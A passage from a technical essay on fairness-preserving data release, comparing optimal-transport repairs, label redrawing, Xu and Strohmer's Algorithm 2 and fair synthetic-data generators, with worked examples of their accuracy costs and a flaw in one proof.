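*Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) solves the same problem for a different transformation by averaging over the unknown target. Here, the holder can draw an artificial target Y′ at random from the distribution of Y among people with the same X and Z, use it in the map in place of Y, and keep only X̃. Within each group, (X, Y′) has the same distribution as (X, Y), so X̃ has the barycenter's distribution and remains independent of Z. In the running example, a new person's released feature is 0.96x plus noise with a standard deviation of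 0.19. Using the average target instead of a random one can make X̃ depend on Z, because it can reduce the spread of X̃ more in one group than in the other.

A model also looks more accurate on the released rows than it will be on new people, because the map used the true targets to compute the released features. The prediction 1 + 2X̃ has a mean squared error of 1.37 on the released rows. For new people, whose features are computed with artificial targets, the error is 1.65, measured against the Ỹ that their true targets would have produced.

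### Why separate transport is not enough

A holder could avoid this difficulty by transporting X and Y separately. The features then need no target, and a new person's X̃ is simply x. The target moves to a common distribution with mean 1 and variance 5.24:

- group 0: Ỹ = 1 + 1.62Y;
- group 1: Ỹ = 1 + 0.72(Y − 2).

Each column is now independent of Z, but the two together are not. Shifting a column and rescaling it by a positive factor does not change its correlation with another column, so the correlation between X̃ and Ỹ remains 0.71 in group 0 and 0.95 in group 1. People whose released target is far from the value predicted from their feature are more likely to belong to group 0. The best guess of a person's group from their released row is right about 70% of the time.

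Attribute-aware models can use the difference too. The average of Ỹ given X̃ is 1 + 1.62X̃ in group 0 and 1 + 2.17X̃ in group 1, so even the conditional-expectation constraint fails. Sohn and colleagues treat separate independence of X̃ and Ỹ as enough to make any trained model fair, which is correct for the models they consider, since those do not receive the attribute. But such models' predictions for new people are fair as long as X̃ is independent of the attribute, whether or not Ỹ is.

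Remark 6.1 in Xu and Strohmer's 2023 paper, on applying their algorithm to both features and target, could mean transporting them together or one at a time. Only transporting them together enforces the joint constraint the paper defines. The journal's page for the paper links to code, and a data holder who uses such code can check how it treats the target by computing the correlation between X̃ and Ỹ within each group after the transformation. If the correlations differ between groups, the pair still depends on Z.

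### Redrawing the labels

A third construction keeps the simple feature map and replaces the targets. The holder first makes X̃ independent of Z, as in the previous section. It then estimates the pooled distribution of Y given X̃, ignoring group membership, and gives each row a new target drawn at random from that distribution. Call the pooled distribution q(y | x). For a row from group z,

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) · p(y | x, z) = p(x) · q(y | x).

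The first step holds for any distribution. The second holds because X̃ is independent of Z and the holder drew the label using X̃ alone. The result does not depend on z, so (X̃, Ỹ) ⊥ Z.

The proof does not require q to be correct. If the holder draws the labels using only X̃ and fresh randomness, a poor estimate of the pooled distribution makes them less useful but adds no dependence on the group, so any leak in the released pair must come from X̃. With stacked transport, an error in one group's covariance matrix leaves the relation between feature and target different across the groups.

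For a yes-or-no target, the holder can train a model to predict the probability of a yes from X̃, then randomly assign each row a yes with that probability. For a numerical target, it can copy the Y of a randomly chosen row with a similar X̃, from any group. It should exclude the row itself from the candidates. If it chose among ten rows including the original, a tenth of the people would keep their own targets, and a tenth of the gap between the groups would remain.

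In the running example, the pooled distribution at any X̃ is an equal mixture of the two groups' distributions. At X̃ = 2, half the new labels are near 2 and half near 8, in both groups. Their average is 5, the same as for the original targets at X̃ = 2. In general E(Ỹ | X̃) = E(Y | X̃), so an attribute-blind model trained on plenty of data learns the same function as it would from the original labels. The extra noise in the labels matters more when data are scarce.

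The table compares the options in the running example. Its approval rates come from applying the best attribute-aware model, with the lender's cut-off of 3, to new people.

| | Target unchanged | Separate transport | Stacked transport | Redrawn labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of X̃ with the released target, groups 0 and 1 | 0.71 and 0.95 | 0.71 and 0.95 | 0.86 in both | 0.76 in both |
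| Best guess of the group from a released row | 82% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Approved, groups 0 and 1 | 0.1% and 37% | 11% and 18% | 15% of both | 16% of both |

Redrawn labels don't record individuals' actual outcomes. Someone who repaid a loan may appear in the released table as a defaulter, so the table is unsuitable for looking people up or checking past decisions. Stacked transport also changes the targets, but each released target still depends on the person's original target.

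### Optimised pre-processing

Calmon and colleagues had already considered randomly changing both features and labels. Their method applies to features with a limited number of values and a binary target. It sets the probability that a person with given features, label and group receives each possible new combination of features and label. It chooses these probabilities to keep the overall distribution of the data as close as possible to the original, while keeping the share of each label in each group within a factor of 1 ± ε of a common target share and the expected change to any one person's record below a limit. This optimisation problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution.

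One test of the method used about 5,000 records of US criminal defendants, with reoffending as the label and race and sex as the sensitive attributes. A very large penalty discouraged changing anyone's label from "did not reoffend" to "reoffended". The share labelled as reoffending fell from 59% to 40% among African-American men and from 43% to 40% among white men, and stayed the same for women.

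The first condition concerns only the label, so the new features may still depend on Z and the joint constraint need not hold. An attribute-aware model that estimates the label probabilities well gives each group nearly the same average prediction, because the groups have nearly equal shares of positive labels. This is not guaranteed for an attribute-blind model, and equal averages do not ensure equal approval rates at a cut-off. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, describes a widely available implementation as guaranteeing fairness in the dataset, not in the model's outcomes.

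Calmon and colleagues cover attribute-blind models by also requiring that the new label depend on the group only through the new features, which makes the problem non-convex. One of their two remedies sets the distribution of the new label given the new features equal to that of Y given X in the original population. This closely resembles label redrawing. They show that this choice best preserves the overall distribution under a broad class of distance measures, although it can make the other conditions impossible to meet. Combined with features independent of Z, it would satisfy the joint constraint.

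The limit on individual changes is essential because, without it, the holder could easily achieve joint independence by replacing every record with a random draw from the whole population. The released pairs would be independent of Z and their overall distribution would match the population's, but a new applicant's features would be replaced with those of a randomly chosen person.

### Generators of synthetic data

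Synthetic data raise the same difficulty, since their records correspond to no real person. The simplest "fair" generator imitates the real features and targets and assigns the sensitive attribute at random. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) calls such data "naively fair". The generated features and targets are independent of the artificial attribute, but models trained on them still discriminate between real groups. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes a user who confidently deploys such a model and then finds indirect discrimination. In the running example, a perfect imitation of X and Y produces the same model as the raw data, with the same gap of 2.9 between the real groups' average predictions.

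Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *FairGAN*, tried to remove the dependence on the real attribute. Their system is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce records that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. The generator receives a group and random noise, and produces features and a target for that group. One discriminator compares the generated records, including the group, with real records. Another tries to tell from the features and target alone which group a generated record belongs to. With ideal discriminators, the generator minimises, up to a constant,

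2 · JSD(real records, generated records) + 2λ · JSD(generated group 1, generated group 0),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between distributions that is zero only when they are equal. The second term is zero exactly when the generated pair satisfies the joint constraint.

If the real groups differ, both terms cannot be zero at once. Slightly separating identical generated groups brings them closer to the real groups and adds almost nothing to the second term, so at any finite weight λ the best generator leaves some dependence. Xu, Yuan and colleagues measured this dependence on the Adult census data with λ = 1. A linear classifier that predicted sex from the features had an average error rate of 15% on the real data and 39% on the generated data, where full independence would give 50%. A more flexible classifier, or one that also used the target, might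 have had a lower error rate. *Fairness GAN* (2018) also generates features and target, but applies its fairness penalty only to the target.

Even a generator that satisfied the joint constraint would not guarantee parity for real people. Xu, Yuan and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on their data can achieve parity on real data, but this does not follow from the independence of the generated features. Suppose the synthetic records follow the stacked barycenter of the running example. A model trained on them learns 1 + 2X̃. If a lender applies it to the original feature X, its average prediction is −1 in group 0 and 3 in group 1, a wider gap than the raw data would have produced. A transport map can transform a new person's features before the model uses them, but a generator that only produces records does not provide one. *Synthetic Data* (2022) notes more generally that a model's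 fairness depends on the distribution of the features it receives, and may disappear when a model trained on synthetic data is applied to real data.

DECAF, an earlier generator, avoids the problem differently. It builds records along a causal graph, a diagram of which columns influence which, and cuts the connections through which the attribute affects the target. To achieve parity, it breaks the target's link to every feature that the attribute has influenced, so a well-trained model would not rely on those features, even in their original form. The features can still reveal the group, so the joint constraint does not hold. In *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) applied DECAF's three sets of cuts to ten very different generators, and the cuts reduced disparities in all of them. The cuts for statistical parity reduced accuracy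 the most.

Papers on newer generators do not always make this distinction clear. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) draws the sensitive attribute from a uniform distribution, generates each record to match it, and concludes that the synthetic data satisfy parity by construction. Uniform sampling makes the groups equal in size, but a generator that reproduces each group faithfully also reproduces any difference between their targets. In the running example, the two groups are already equal in size, yet their average targets are 0 and 2.

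## Equalising the conditional expectation of the target

Joint independence protects the released rows against almost any later use, including many that the data holder may not care about. A holder who expects users to train ordinary predictive models can use the weaker conditional-expectation constraint. It equalises only the average target given the features and the group, which is what such models learn.

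### From the trained model to the ideal predictor

If a data holder could correct predictions after training, it would not need to change the data. Xu and Strohmer show that the most accurate predictions satisfying parity come from finding the barycenter of the groups' distributions of E(Y | X, Z) and moving each group's predictions onto it. In practice, a user has only a model's estimate of E(Y | X, Z), so the correction must be repeated for each new model.

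A holder who releases data before training cannot do this. The user picks a class of functions, such as linear functions or neural networks of a certain size, and training selects the function f in that class that best fits Ỹ. Whether f meets the obvious requirement, f(X̃, Z) ⊥ Z, depends on the class, which the holder does not know.

Xu and Strohmer therefore replace f with the function it approximates, E(Ỹ | X̃, Z), which does not depend on the user's choice of model. They make a similar substitution when measuring accuracy. Writing ‖·‖ for the root mean square, any attribute-blind model f satisfies

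‖Y − f(X̃)‖ ≤ ‖Y − E(Ỹ | X̃)‖ + ‖E(Ỹ | X̃) − f(X̃)‖.

The holder controls the first term on the right and the user controls the second. The holder looks for the release that minimises the first term while satisfying the constraint. That term contains the ideal predictor without Z, whereas the constraint contains the one with Z. These can be different functions, and a proof discussed below does not account for this.

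Xu and Strohmer also restrict the transformations so that the released data stays based on the real data. X̃ may depend only on X and Z, and Ỹ only on Y and Z. This rules out label redrawing, which computes new targets from X̃.

### How fit and parity are related

The main argument for the substitution is that the better a model estimates E(Ỹ | X̃, Z), the closer its predictions come to parity. A short calculation makes this precise. Let g be the ideal predictor, and let r_z be the root mean square of f − g within group z. Pairing each person's prediction with their ideal prediction is one way of moving the first distribution onto the second, so the Wasserstein distance between the two is at most r_z. Since g has the same distribution in both groups, the distance between the groups' predictions is at most

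r_0 + r_1 ≤ r / √(p_0 p_1),

where r is the root mean square of f − g over the whole population. For groups of equal size the bound is 2r. If one group makes up a tenth of the population, it is 3.3r. The difference between the groups' average predictions obeys the same bound.

A perfect fit therefore gives perfect parity and a near-perfect fit gives near parity, but a better fit does not always improve parity. Suppose the ideal predictor is 1 + 2X̃ in both groups. A model that predicts 1 for everyone has r = 2 and satisfies parity exactly. A model that predicts 0.5 + 2X̃ in group 0 and 1.5 + 2X̃ in group 1 fits much better, with r = 0.5, but its group averages differ by 1. With a cut-off of 3, it approves 11% of group 0 and 23% of group 1.

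Such a model can look acceptable to its user. In the release constructed next, its mean squared error is 2.47, while the best possible error is 2.22. Xu and Strohmer's second argument does not apply to a model this accurate, because it concerns inaccurate models, which they consider already so unfair that their use of Z matters less.

### Algorithm 2 step by step

The method depends on a property of averages. If T is an affine map, such as T(y) = a + by, then

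E(T(Y) | X̃, Z) = T(E(Y | X̃, Z)).

Applying T to the targets before training thus has the same effect on the ideal predictions as applying T to those predictions afterwards, so the holder can equalise the predictions in advance. Curved maps lack this property. For example, the average of a square is not the square of the average.

Xu and Strohmer use this in Algorithm 2, which the holder runs after repairing the features with Algorithm 1.

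1. In each group, compute the covariance matrix C_z between the target and the repaired features. With S_X for the common covariance matrix of the features, and C_zᵀ for C_z with rows and columns exchanged, compute V_z = C_z S_X⁻¹ C_zᵀ. This is the covariance matrix of the best linear predictions of Y in group z.
2. Find the common matrix S by repeating S = Σ p_z (S^½ V_z S^½)^½ until it stops changing, as for the features.
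3. Compute the maps T_z = V_z^−½ (V_z^½ S V_z^½)^½ V_z^−½.
4. Release Ỹ = T_z (Y − m_z) + m, where m_z is the average target in the group and m is the average in the population.
5. If the target was binary, round the result at random to 0 or 1.

This is the full-strength version. With a single numerical target, the matrices become numbers. Let s_z be the standard deviation of the best linear predictions in group z, and let s be the average of these values weighted by group size. Then

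Ỹ = m + (s / s_z)(Y − m_z).

In the running example, the covariance of feature and target is 1 in group 0 and 3 in group 1, and the feature has variance 1. This gives s_0 = 1, s_1 = 3 and s = 2, so the released targets are

- group 0: Ỹ = 1 + 2Y = 1 + 2X̃ + 2e;
- group 1: Ỹ = 1 + (2/3)(Y − 2) = 1 + 2X̃ + (2/3)e.

The ideal prediction is now 1 + 2X̃ in both groups, and the lender with a cut-off of 3 approves 16% of each group, whether or not its model uses Z. Separate transport multiplied the targets by 1.62 and 0.72 instead, because it matched the spread of the whole target, including the noise, whereas Algorithm 2 matches only the predictable part. Like separate transport, Algorithm 2 can transform a new applicant's features without the target.

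The method works badly when the features predict the target poorly in one group. If s_0 were 0.1 rather than 1, the factor for group 0 would be 15.5, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 15.5. If s_0 were zero, the map would not exist. With several targets, V_z must be invertible, which requires at least as many features as targets.

Nonlinear relations cause a different problem. For non-normal data, Xu and Strohmer relax the constraint to equal means and covariances and assume that V_z is the covariance of the true conditional expectation. Suppose, however, that the average target is X̃ in group 0 and X̃ + X̃² − 1 in group 1, with X̃ standard normal in both. The best linear fit has slope 1 in each group, so Algorithm 2 changes nothing. Linear regression then satisfies parity, but a neural network that fits the curve predicts values above 3 for 0.1% of group 0 and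 6.4% of group 1. The more accurate model is less fair because the released data do not satisfy the constraint on which the alignment argument depends.

### Differences left in the residuals

Even where Algorithm 2 equalises the averages exactly, the scatter around them can differ. In the running example, the residual Ỹ − 1 − 2X̃ has a standard deviation of 2 in group 0 and 2/3 in group 1. A row with a residual of 3 is about 2,700 times as likely to come from group 0, and a row with a residual of 0 is three times as likely to come from group 1. The best rule for guessing a row's group from its residual chooses group 0 when the residual is above about 1.05 or below about −1.05. It is right for 60% of group 0 and 88% of group 1, or 74% overall.

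That is better than the 70% an observer could achieve after separate transport, although separate transport fails the conditional-expectation constraint. A release can bring the ideal predictions closer to parity while making the attribute easier to infer, or the reverse.

The released targets also have different distributions, with variances of 8 in group 0 and 4.4 in group 1. About 24% of group 0 and 17% of group 1 have a released target above 3. A nearest-neighbour model that gives each person in its training data their own target would approve the two groups at these rates.

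Algorithm 2 introduced this difference in noise by rescaling the noise along with the predictable part. In the original data, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Algorithm 2 doubled it in one group and shrank it by a third in the other. Algorithm 2 would remove a difference in noise only if the noise in each group were already proportional to s_z.

### Two readings of the constraint

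Xu and Strohmer write the constraint as "X̃, E(Ỹ | X̃, Z) ⊥ Z". The comma could mean either that X̃ and E(Ỹ | X̃, Z) are each independent of Z or that they are jointly independent of Z. The paper's notation section supports the first reading, since it requires only that the distributions of E(Ỹ | X̃, Z) agree.

The earlier sign-reversal example satisfies only the separate reading. Its target is Ỹ = ZX̃, where the group Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The ideal attribute-aware prediction is ZX̃, so Z can be recovered from it and X̃ together, while the best attribute-blind prediction is 0 for everyone.

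The leak matters when one model's output becomes another's input, which Xu and Strohmer discuss. Suppose a second organisation receives both X̃ and the prediction, and approves only people for whom both are positive. It approves half of the group with Z = 1 and nobody in the group with Z = −1, although each input on its own satisfies parity.

The separate reading can also fail with a single linear model. Let the average target be X̃ in group 0. In group 1, let it depend only on |X̃|, rescaled by rank so that it also follows N(0, 1). The ideal predictions then have the same distribution in both groups. But the best straight line in group 1 is flat, so a regression that fits a separate line to each group predicts X̃ in group 0 and 0 for everyone in group 1. With a cut-off of 1, it approves 16% of group 0 and none of group 1.

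Algorithm 2 can produce releases that satisfy only the separate reading. If the slope in group 1 of the running example were −3 instead of 3, V_1 would still be 9, and the algorithm would apply the same maps. The ideal predictions would be 1 + 2X̃ in group 0 and 1 − 2X̃ in group 1. An attribute-blind model would then predict 1 for everyone, whereas with the original targets its slope would have been −1.

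With several features, the two groups can get different predictors even if no slope changes sign. Suppose A and B are independent features, each following N(0, 1) in both groups, and the average target is A in group 0 and B in group 1. The predictions have the same spread in both groups, so Algorithm 2 changes nothing. An attribute-aware model predicts 2 for someone in group 0 with A = 2 and B = 0, but 0 for someone in group 1 with the same features. For a single target, the algorithm gives both groups the same linear predictor only if their regression coefficients are positive multiples of each other, which is rarely exactly true of real data.

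### The last equality in the proof of Theorem 5.1

Theorem 5.1 states that, when features and target are jointly normal within each group, Algorithms 1 and 2 produce an optimal release. The proof is meant to show that an attribute-blind user who trains on this release learns the barycenter of the ideal predictions.

Write B_z(x) = T_z(E(Y | X̃ = x, Z = z)) for the transported ideal prediction in group z. The proof correctly derives

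E(Ỹ | X̃ = x) = Σ p_z B_z(x).

Its last equality then replaces this average with B_Z(X̃), the transported prediction for a person's own group. Both could be called the "barycenter", since B_z(X̃) has the barycenter's distribution in every group. But the functions B_z can differ even when these distributions are equal. In the sign-reversal example, B_z(x) is x in one group and −x in the other, so the average is 0, while B_Z(X̃) is ZX̃.

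The theorem excludes the case Y = ZX̃ because it requires some scatter around the line. Setting Y = ZX̃ + e, where e is independent noise, meets that requirement without changing either side of the equality, so the counterexample still holds. Xu repeats the step unchanged in his dissertation, as part of Theorem 4.3.1.

### Requiring independence of the pair

The pair reading removes the problem. It is equivalent to two conditions: X̃ ⊥ Z and

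E(Ỹ | X̃, Z) = E(Ỹ | X̃).

To prove this, write M for E(Ỹ | X̃, Z), and suppose first that (X̃, M) ⊥ Z. Then X̃ ⊥ Z, and among people with the same X̃ = x, M has the same distribution in every group. Because M is a function of X̃ and Z, it takes only one value at x within each group, so that value must be the same in every group. M is therefore a function of X̃ alone. Averaging M over the groups at a given X̃ gives E(Ỹ | X̃), and since M does not vary between the groups, M = E(Ỹ | X̃).

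Conversely, suppose X̃ ⊥ Z and M = E(Ỹ | X̃). Then (X̃, M) is a function of X̃, so it is independent of Z.

Under this condition all the functions B_z agree, so their average equals each of them and the last equality holds. The rest of the theorem does not follow, because it also relies on the claim that the barycenter features are the most informative, which the ZX counterexample refutes.

Statisticians call the displayed equation conditional mean independence. According to *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks* (2025), it means that adding the extra variable, here Z, to a regression does not reduce the mean squared error of its predictions. Full conditional independence is stronger because it requires the target's whole conditional distribution, not just its mean, to be the same. *Testing Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) notes that tests for the weaker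 condition have received considerably less attention, despite its practical importance.

Requiring the pair (X̃, Ỹ) to be independent of Z also protects against unfair predictions from models too simple to learn the ideal predictor. Suppose the user's class of models allows Z to be fixed at one value for everyone, as linear regressions and decision trees do. Any model in the class approximates E(Ỹ | X̃) best in some group, and applying that group's version to everyone cannot increase the error, because X̃ has the same distribution in every group. So some best model in the class ignores Z, and for linear regression, whose best predictions are unique, every best model does. Predictions can still depend on Z if the sample is small or if the user deliberately makes them depend on it.

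A holder can satisfy the pair reading by shifting each target instead of rescaling it:

Ỹ = Y − E(Y | X̃, Z) + E(Y | X̃).

This replaces the group's average target at X̃ with the population's and keeps each person's deviation from the group's average. In the running example, the holder adds 1 + X̃ to the targets in group 0 and subtracts it from those in group 1. Both groups then have Ỹ = 1 + 2X̃ + e, which satisfies even the joint constraint because the noise already had the same distribution in both groups.

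| | Target unchanged | Algorithm 2 | Shifted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal prediction, groups 0 and 1 | X̃ and 2 + 3X̃ | 1 + 2X̃ in both | 1 + 2X̃ in both |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 in both | 2 and 0.67 | 1 in both |
| Best guess of the group from a released row | 82% | 74% | 50% |
| Released targets above 3 | 1.7% and 38% | 24% and 17% | 19% in both |

The shift depends on X̃ as well as on Y and Z, so it lies outside the transformations that Xu and Strohmer allow. To compute it, the holder must estimate the average target in each group as a function of the features, and errors in that estimate leave a difference between the groups. But unlike Algorithm 2, the shift handles curved relations and opposite slopes.

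### Binary targets

For a yes-or-no target, the pair reading and the joint constraint are equivalent. If Ỹ is 0 or 1, its average is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution. So if E(Ỹ | X̃, Z) = E(Ỹ | X̃), then p(y | x, z) = p(y | x). Since X̃ ⊥ Z as well, the pair (X̃, Ỹ) is independent of Z, as it is with redrawn labels. Conversely, the joint constraint implies the pair reading for any target.

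The separate reading is still weaker. If X̃ is a fair coin toss, and Ỹ is X̃ in group 0 and 1 − X̃ in group 1, the ideal predictions are fair coin tosses in both groups, but comparing X̃ with Ỹ reveals everyone's group.

The equivalence extends to targets with several categories if each category has its own column of zeros and ones, because the averages are then the probabilities of the categories. It fails if the holder codes three categories as 0, 1 and 2 in one column, because a group in which everyone is coded 1 has the same average as a group split evenly between 0 and 2.

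It is not enough for the target to be binary before the transformation, because Algorithm 2 turns zeros and ones into other numbers. In the following example, X̃ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the groups are the same size. The rounding uses the corrected formula given for binary features.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Y = 1, at X̃ = −1 and X̃ = 1 | 20% and 40% | 30% and 90% |
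| Mapped value of an original 0 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Mapped value of an original 1 | 1.85 | 0.72 |
| Average mapped value, at X̃ = −1 and X̃ = 1 | 0.25 and 0.65 | 0.25 and 0.65 |
| Chance of a 1 after rounding | 20% and 40% | 20% and 40% |

Before rounding, the release satisfies the pair reading, yet any single target value identifies the group. After rounding, the target is binary again, the chances still agree, and the joint constraint holds. However, a model trained on the rounded labels predicts probabilities of 20% and 40%, while the average chances in the original population are 25% and 65%. Users would have to double each prediction and subtract 0.15. Label redrawing gives 25% and 65% directly, so it is simpler for a binary target.

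### Predictions other than the mean

The constraint suits squared error and, for a binary target, the logarithmic loss used in logistic regression, because the conditional mean is the best prediction under both.

Other methods learn properties of the target that the constraint does not restrict. After Algorithm 2, the 90th percentile of Ỹ in the running example is 3.56 + 2X̃ in group 0 and 1.85 + 2X̃ in group 1. A cautious lender might approve only applicants whose 10th percentile, the value they have a 90% chance of exceeding, is above 0. With a well-trained attribute-aware model, the lender would approve 22% of group 0 and 53% of group 1. A model that predicts the variance of the target would return 4 for everyone in group 0 and 0.44 for everyone in group 1, so its output would identify the group.

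The medians can differ even when the conditional expectations are equal. For example, among people with the same features, the target might be 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise in one group, and always 1 in the other. The average is 1 in both groups, but the median is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. A model trained on absolute error, which learns the median, would treat the two groups differently.

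Economists accept the same limitation when they only need an average. *Testing the identification of causal effects in observational data* (2022) uses conditional mean independence to study the average effect of a treatment, and imposes no condition on other properties such as the variance. Xu's dissertation lists loss functions other than squared error among its open problems. Attribute-blind models are safe in all these cases because the features remain independent of Z.

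## What each constraint costs in accuracy

Xu and Strohmer rank the three constraints by how much accuracy they sacrifice, with stronger constraints sacrificing more. This ranking does not hold in general for attribute-blind models, because all three constraints can allow exactly the same accuracy. Differences in accuracy arise for attribute-aware models and from how a data holder changes the labels.

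### The lowest error compatible with parity

Any prediction that satisfies parity has a mean squared error of at least

E[(Y − E(Y | X, Z))²] + Σ p_z · W²(μ_z, μ̄),

where μ_z is the distribution of the ideal predictions E(Y | X, Z) in group z, and μ̄ is the barycenter of these distributions. The first term is the unavoidable error, which remains even if a model uses Z freely. The second is the price of parity. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, proved this independently for a single numerical target. Xu and Strohmer extended it to several targets in their Lemma 3.1, and *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) still uses the same projection onto the barycenter.

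The proof splits the squared error of any prediction into the unavoidable error and the average squared distance between the prediction and the ideal one. Under parity, predictions have the same distribution ν in every group. Pairing each person's ideal prediction with their fair one is one way to move μ_z onto ν, so the average squared distance in group z is at least W²(μ_z, ν). The barycenter is the ν that minimizes the weighted sum of these squared distances, and the transport maps attain that minimum.

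In the running example, the ideal predictions follow N(0, 1) in group 0 and N(2, 9) in group 1, and their barycenter is N(1, 4). Moving each group's predictions to the barycenter changes their mean by 1 and their standard deviation by 1, which adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the error. The unavoidable error is 1, so the lowest error compatible with parity is 3.

Chzhen and colleagues use salaries to explain the best fair prediction. A candidate's fair salary is the average of their own market salary and that of the candidate at the same rank in the other group, weighted by group size. In the running example, the ideal prediction is 1 for someone in group 0 with X̃ = 1 and 5 for their counterpart in group 1. Both receive a fair prediction of 3, which is 1 + 2X̃.

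The formula of Le Gouic and colleagues also gives the accuracy loss under weaker criteria. A lender that only wants equal average predictions can shift each group's predictions by 1 and leave the spreads alone, for a loss of 1 instead of the 2 under parity. In this example, half the loss under parity comes from equalizing the averages and half from equalizing the spreads. With only the averages equalized, the predictions are 1 + X̃ in group 0 and 1 + 3X̃ in group 1, so with a cut-off of 3 the lender approves 2.3% of group 0 and 25% of group 1.

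The benchmark compares fair predictions with those of a model that has access to Z. Parity reduces accuracy less for a user who never had Z. If the data holder deletes Z and releases X and Y, the best model has an error of 1.72, which parity raises to 3.

### Why the three constraints can tie

Take any released features X̃ that are independent of Z, and let h(X̃) be the function that an attribute-blind model learns from the release. What matters to the user is how well h predicts the original target Y for new people:

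E[(Y − h(X̃))²] = E[(Y − E(Y | X̃))²] + E[(E(Y | X̃) − h(X̃))²].

The first term on the right depends only on the features. The second is zero when h = E(Y | X̃), which is what a good model learns if the holder leaves the target unchanged. Changing the target cannot improve on this, so with the same features, the conditional-expectation and joint constraints can at best match the accuracy of the representation-only constraint.

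They do tie if the holder may redraw the labels from the pooled distribution of Y given X̃. Redrawn labels satisfy the joint constraint and leave the average target at each X̃ unchanged, so the second term is zero. This tie contradicts the ranking when accuracy is measured by the distance between Y and E(Ỹ | X̃), which is the measure Xu and Strohmer minimise.

The tie extends beyond squared error because, with the exact pooled distribution, (X̃, Ỹ) has the same distribution as (X̃, Y). An attribute-blind user with plenty of rows therefore learns the same model from either release under any loss function, and cannot tell which release the holder provided.

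### Where the costs differ

The table compares releases of the running example. Both error columns give the mean squared error of the best models trained on plenty of released data, measured against the original targets of new people. The last column gives the average variance of the released target around the attribute-blind prediction.

| Release | Strongest constraint satisfied | Error, attribute-blind | Error, attribute-aware | Scatter of released target |
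|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target unchanged | Representation-only | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Algorithm 2 | Conditional-expectation | 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Shifted target | Joint | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Redrawn labels | Joint | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stacked transport | Joint | 3.14 | 3.14 | 1.4 |

Stacked transport does slightly worse because the artificial targets add noise to new people's features.

The largest difference is in the attribute-aware column. With the original target, a user who has Z reaches the unavoidable error of 1, but only by giving up parity. The reduction of 2 is exactly the error that parity would add, so a holder who wants parity from such users cannot count it as an advantage of the weaker constraint.

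The conditional-expectation constraint can allow a lower error than the joint constraint if the holder accepts the separate reading. In the variant with a slope of −3 in group 1, the attribute-aware predictions after Algorithm 2, 1 + 2X̃ and 1 − 2X̃, have an error of 3, which equals the benchmark. Under the joint constraint, the best prediction has to be the same function of X̃ in both groups, and no such function has an error below 6. The attribute-blind user has a higher error with Algorithm 2 in this case, because predicting 1 for everyone has an error of 7, while unchanged or redrawn targets would have given an error of 6.

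The tie also depends on being able to redraw labels, which Xu and Strohmer do not allow. They require Ỹ to be a fixed function of Y and Z, which is severe under the joint constraint when the target is yes-or-no. If 30% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 have Y = 1, a fixed function can rename the two labels within each group, but it cannot change how many people share each label. The groups can then match only if everyone gets the same label, which leaves nothing to learn.

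In the earlier binary example, which has these rates, the predictions of 25% and 65% from redrawn labels have a mean squared error of 0.208, against 0.248 for a constant prediction of 45%. Algorithm 2 avoids the restriction by rounding randomly, but its predictions of 20% and 40% have an error of 0.240. Unless users rescale them, these predictions lose most of the accuracy gained from the feature.

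The joint constraint can also reduce accuracy for numerical targets. In the earlier example with independent features A and B, let the target be A plus noise in group 0 and B plus noise in group 1, where the noise has variance 1. The best attribute-blind prediction from the original target is (A + B)/2, with an error of 1.5. If Ỹ is a fixed function of Y and Z, its average given the features can depend only on A in group 0 and only on B in group 1. The joint constraint requires both averages to be the same function of the features, so that function must be constant, and the error rises to 2.

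The scatter of the released target affects accuracy when the user has few rows. Suppose the holder has computed its maps from a large dataset, and a user fits a straight line to 100 released rows of the running example. Sampling error then adds about 0.08 to the user's mean squared error with unchanged or redrawn targets, 0.04 with Algorithm 2 and 0.02 with shifted targets. The strongest constraint can therefore give the easiest data to learn from, because the shift removes group differences that act as noise in an attribute-blind model.

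Redrawing adds more error if the holder itself has little data. If the holder estimates the pooled distribution from the same 100 rows, its sampling error adds to that of the redrawing, and the total roughly doubles to 0.16. Releasing several copies of each row, each with a freshly drawn label, removes most of the increase.

The order changes again for predictions other than the average. At X̃ = 2, the 90th percentile of the original target in the whole population is 8.8. A model trained on redrawn labels learns this value, but one trained on the output of Algorithm 2 learns 6.7, and one trained on shifted targets learns 6.3. Both constructions bring the groups' outcomes together and so understate how widely real outcomes vary. None of the joint releases is suitable for measuring how outcomes differ between the groups, because the constraint removes that difference.

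### General-purpose and tailored features

So far the features have been fixed. Choosing them for one task can save more than any choice of labels. If the holder knows the task, it can release a single feature, the fair prediction itself:

X̃ = T_z(E(Y | X, Z)),

where T_z moves group z's ideal predictions onto their barycenter. People with the released value b hold the same rank in their respective groups. For a single numerical target, the weighted average of the ideal predictions at that rank is b, so E(Y | X̃) = X̃ and the error equals the benchmark. With redrawn labels, this release reaches the benchmark under all three constraints. It is of little use for any other task.

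General-purpose features can fall well short of the benchmark. In the variant with slopes of 1 and −3, the barycenter features allow an attribute-blind error of 6. If the holder also reverses the sign of the feature in group 1, the target rises with the feature in both groups and the error falls to 3. The extra error of 3 comes from building the features without knowing the task, not from any constraint on the labels.

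Sohn and colleagues argue that making all the data fair regularises too strongly, meaning that it restricts the holder more than the task requires. With ρ for their measure of dependence, the highest correlation between functions of the two variables, the argument rests on the inequality

ρ(u(X̃), Z) ≤ ρ(X̃, Z),

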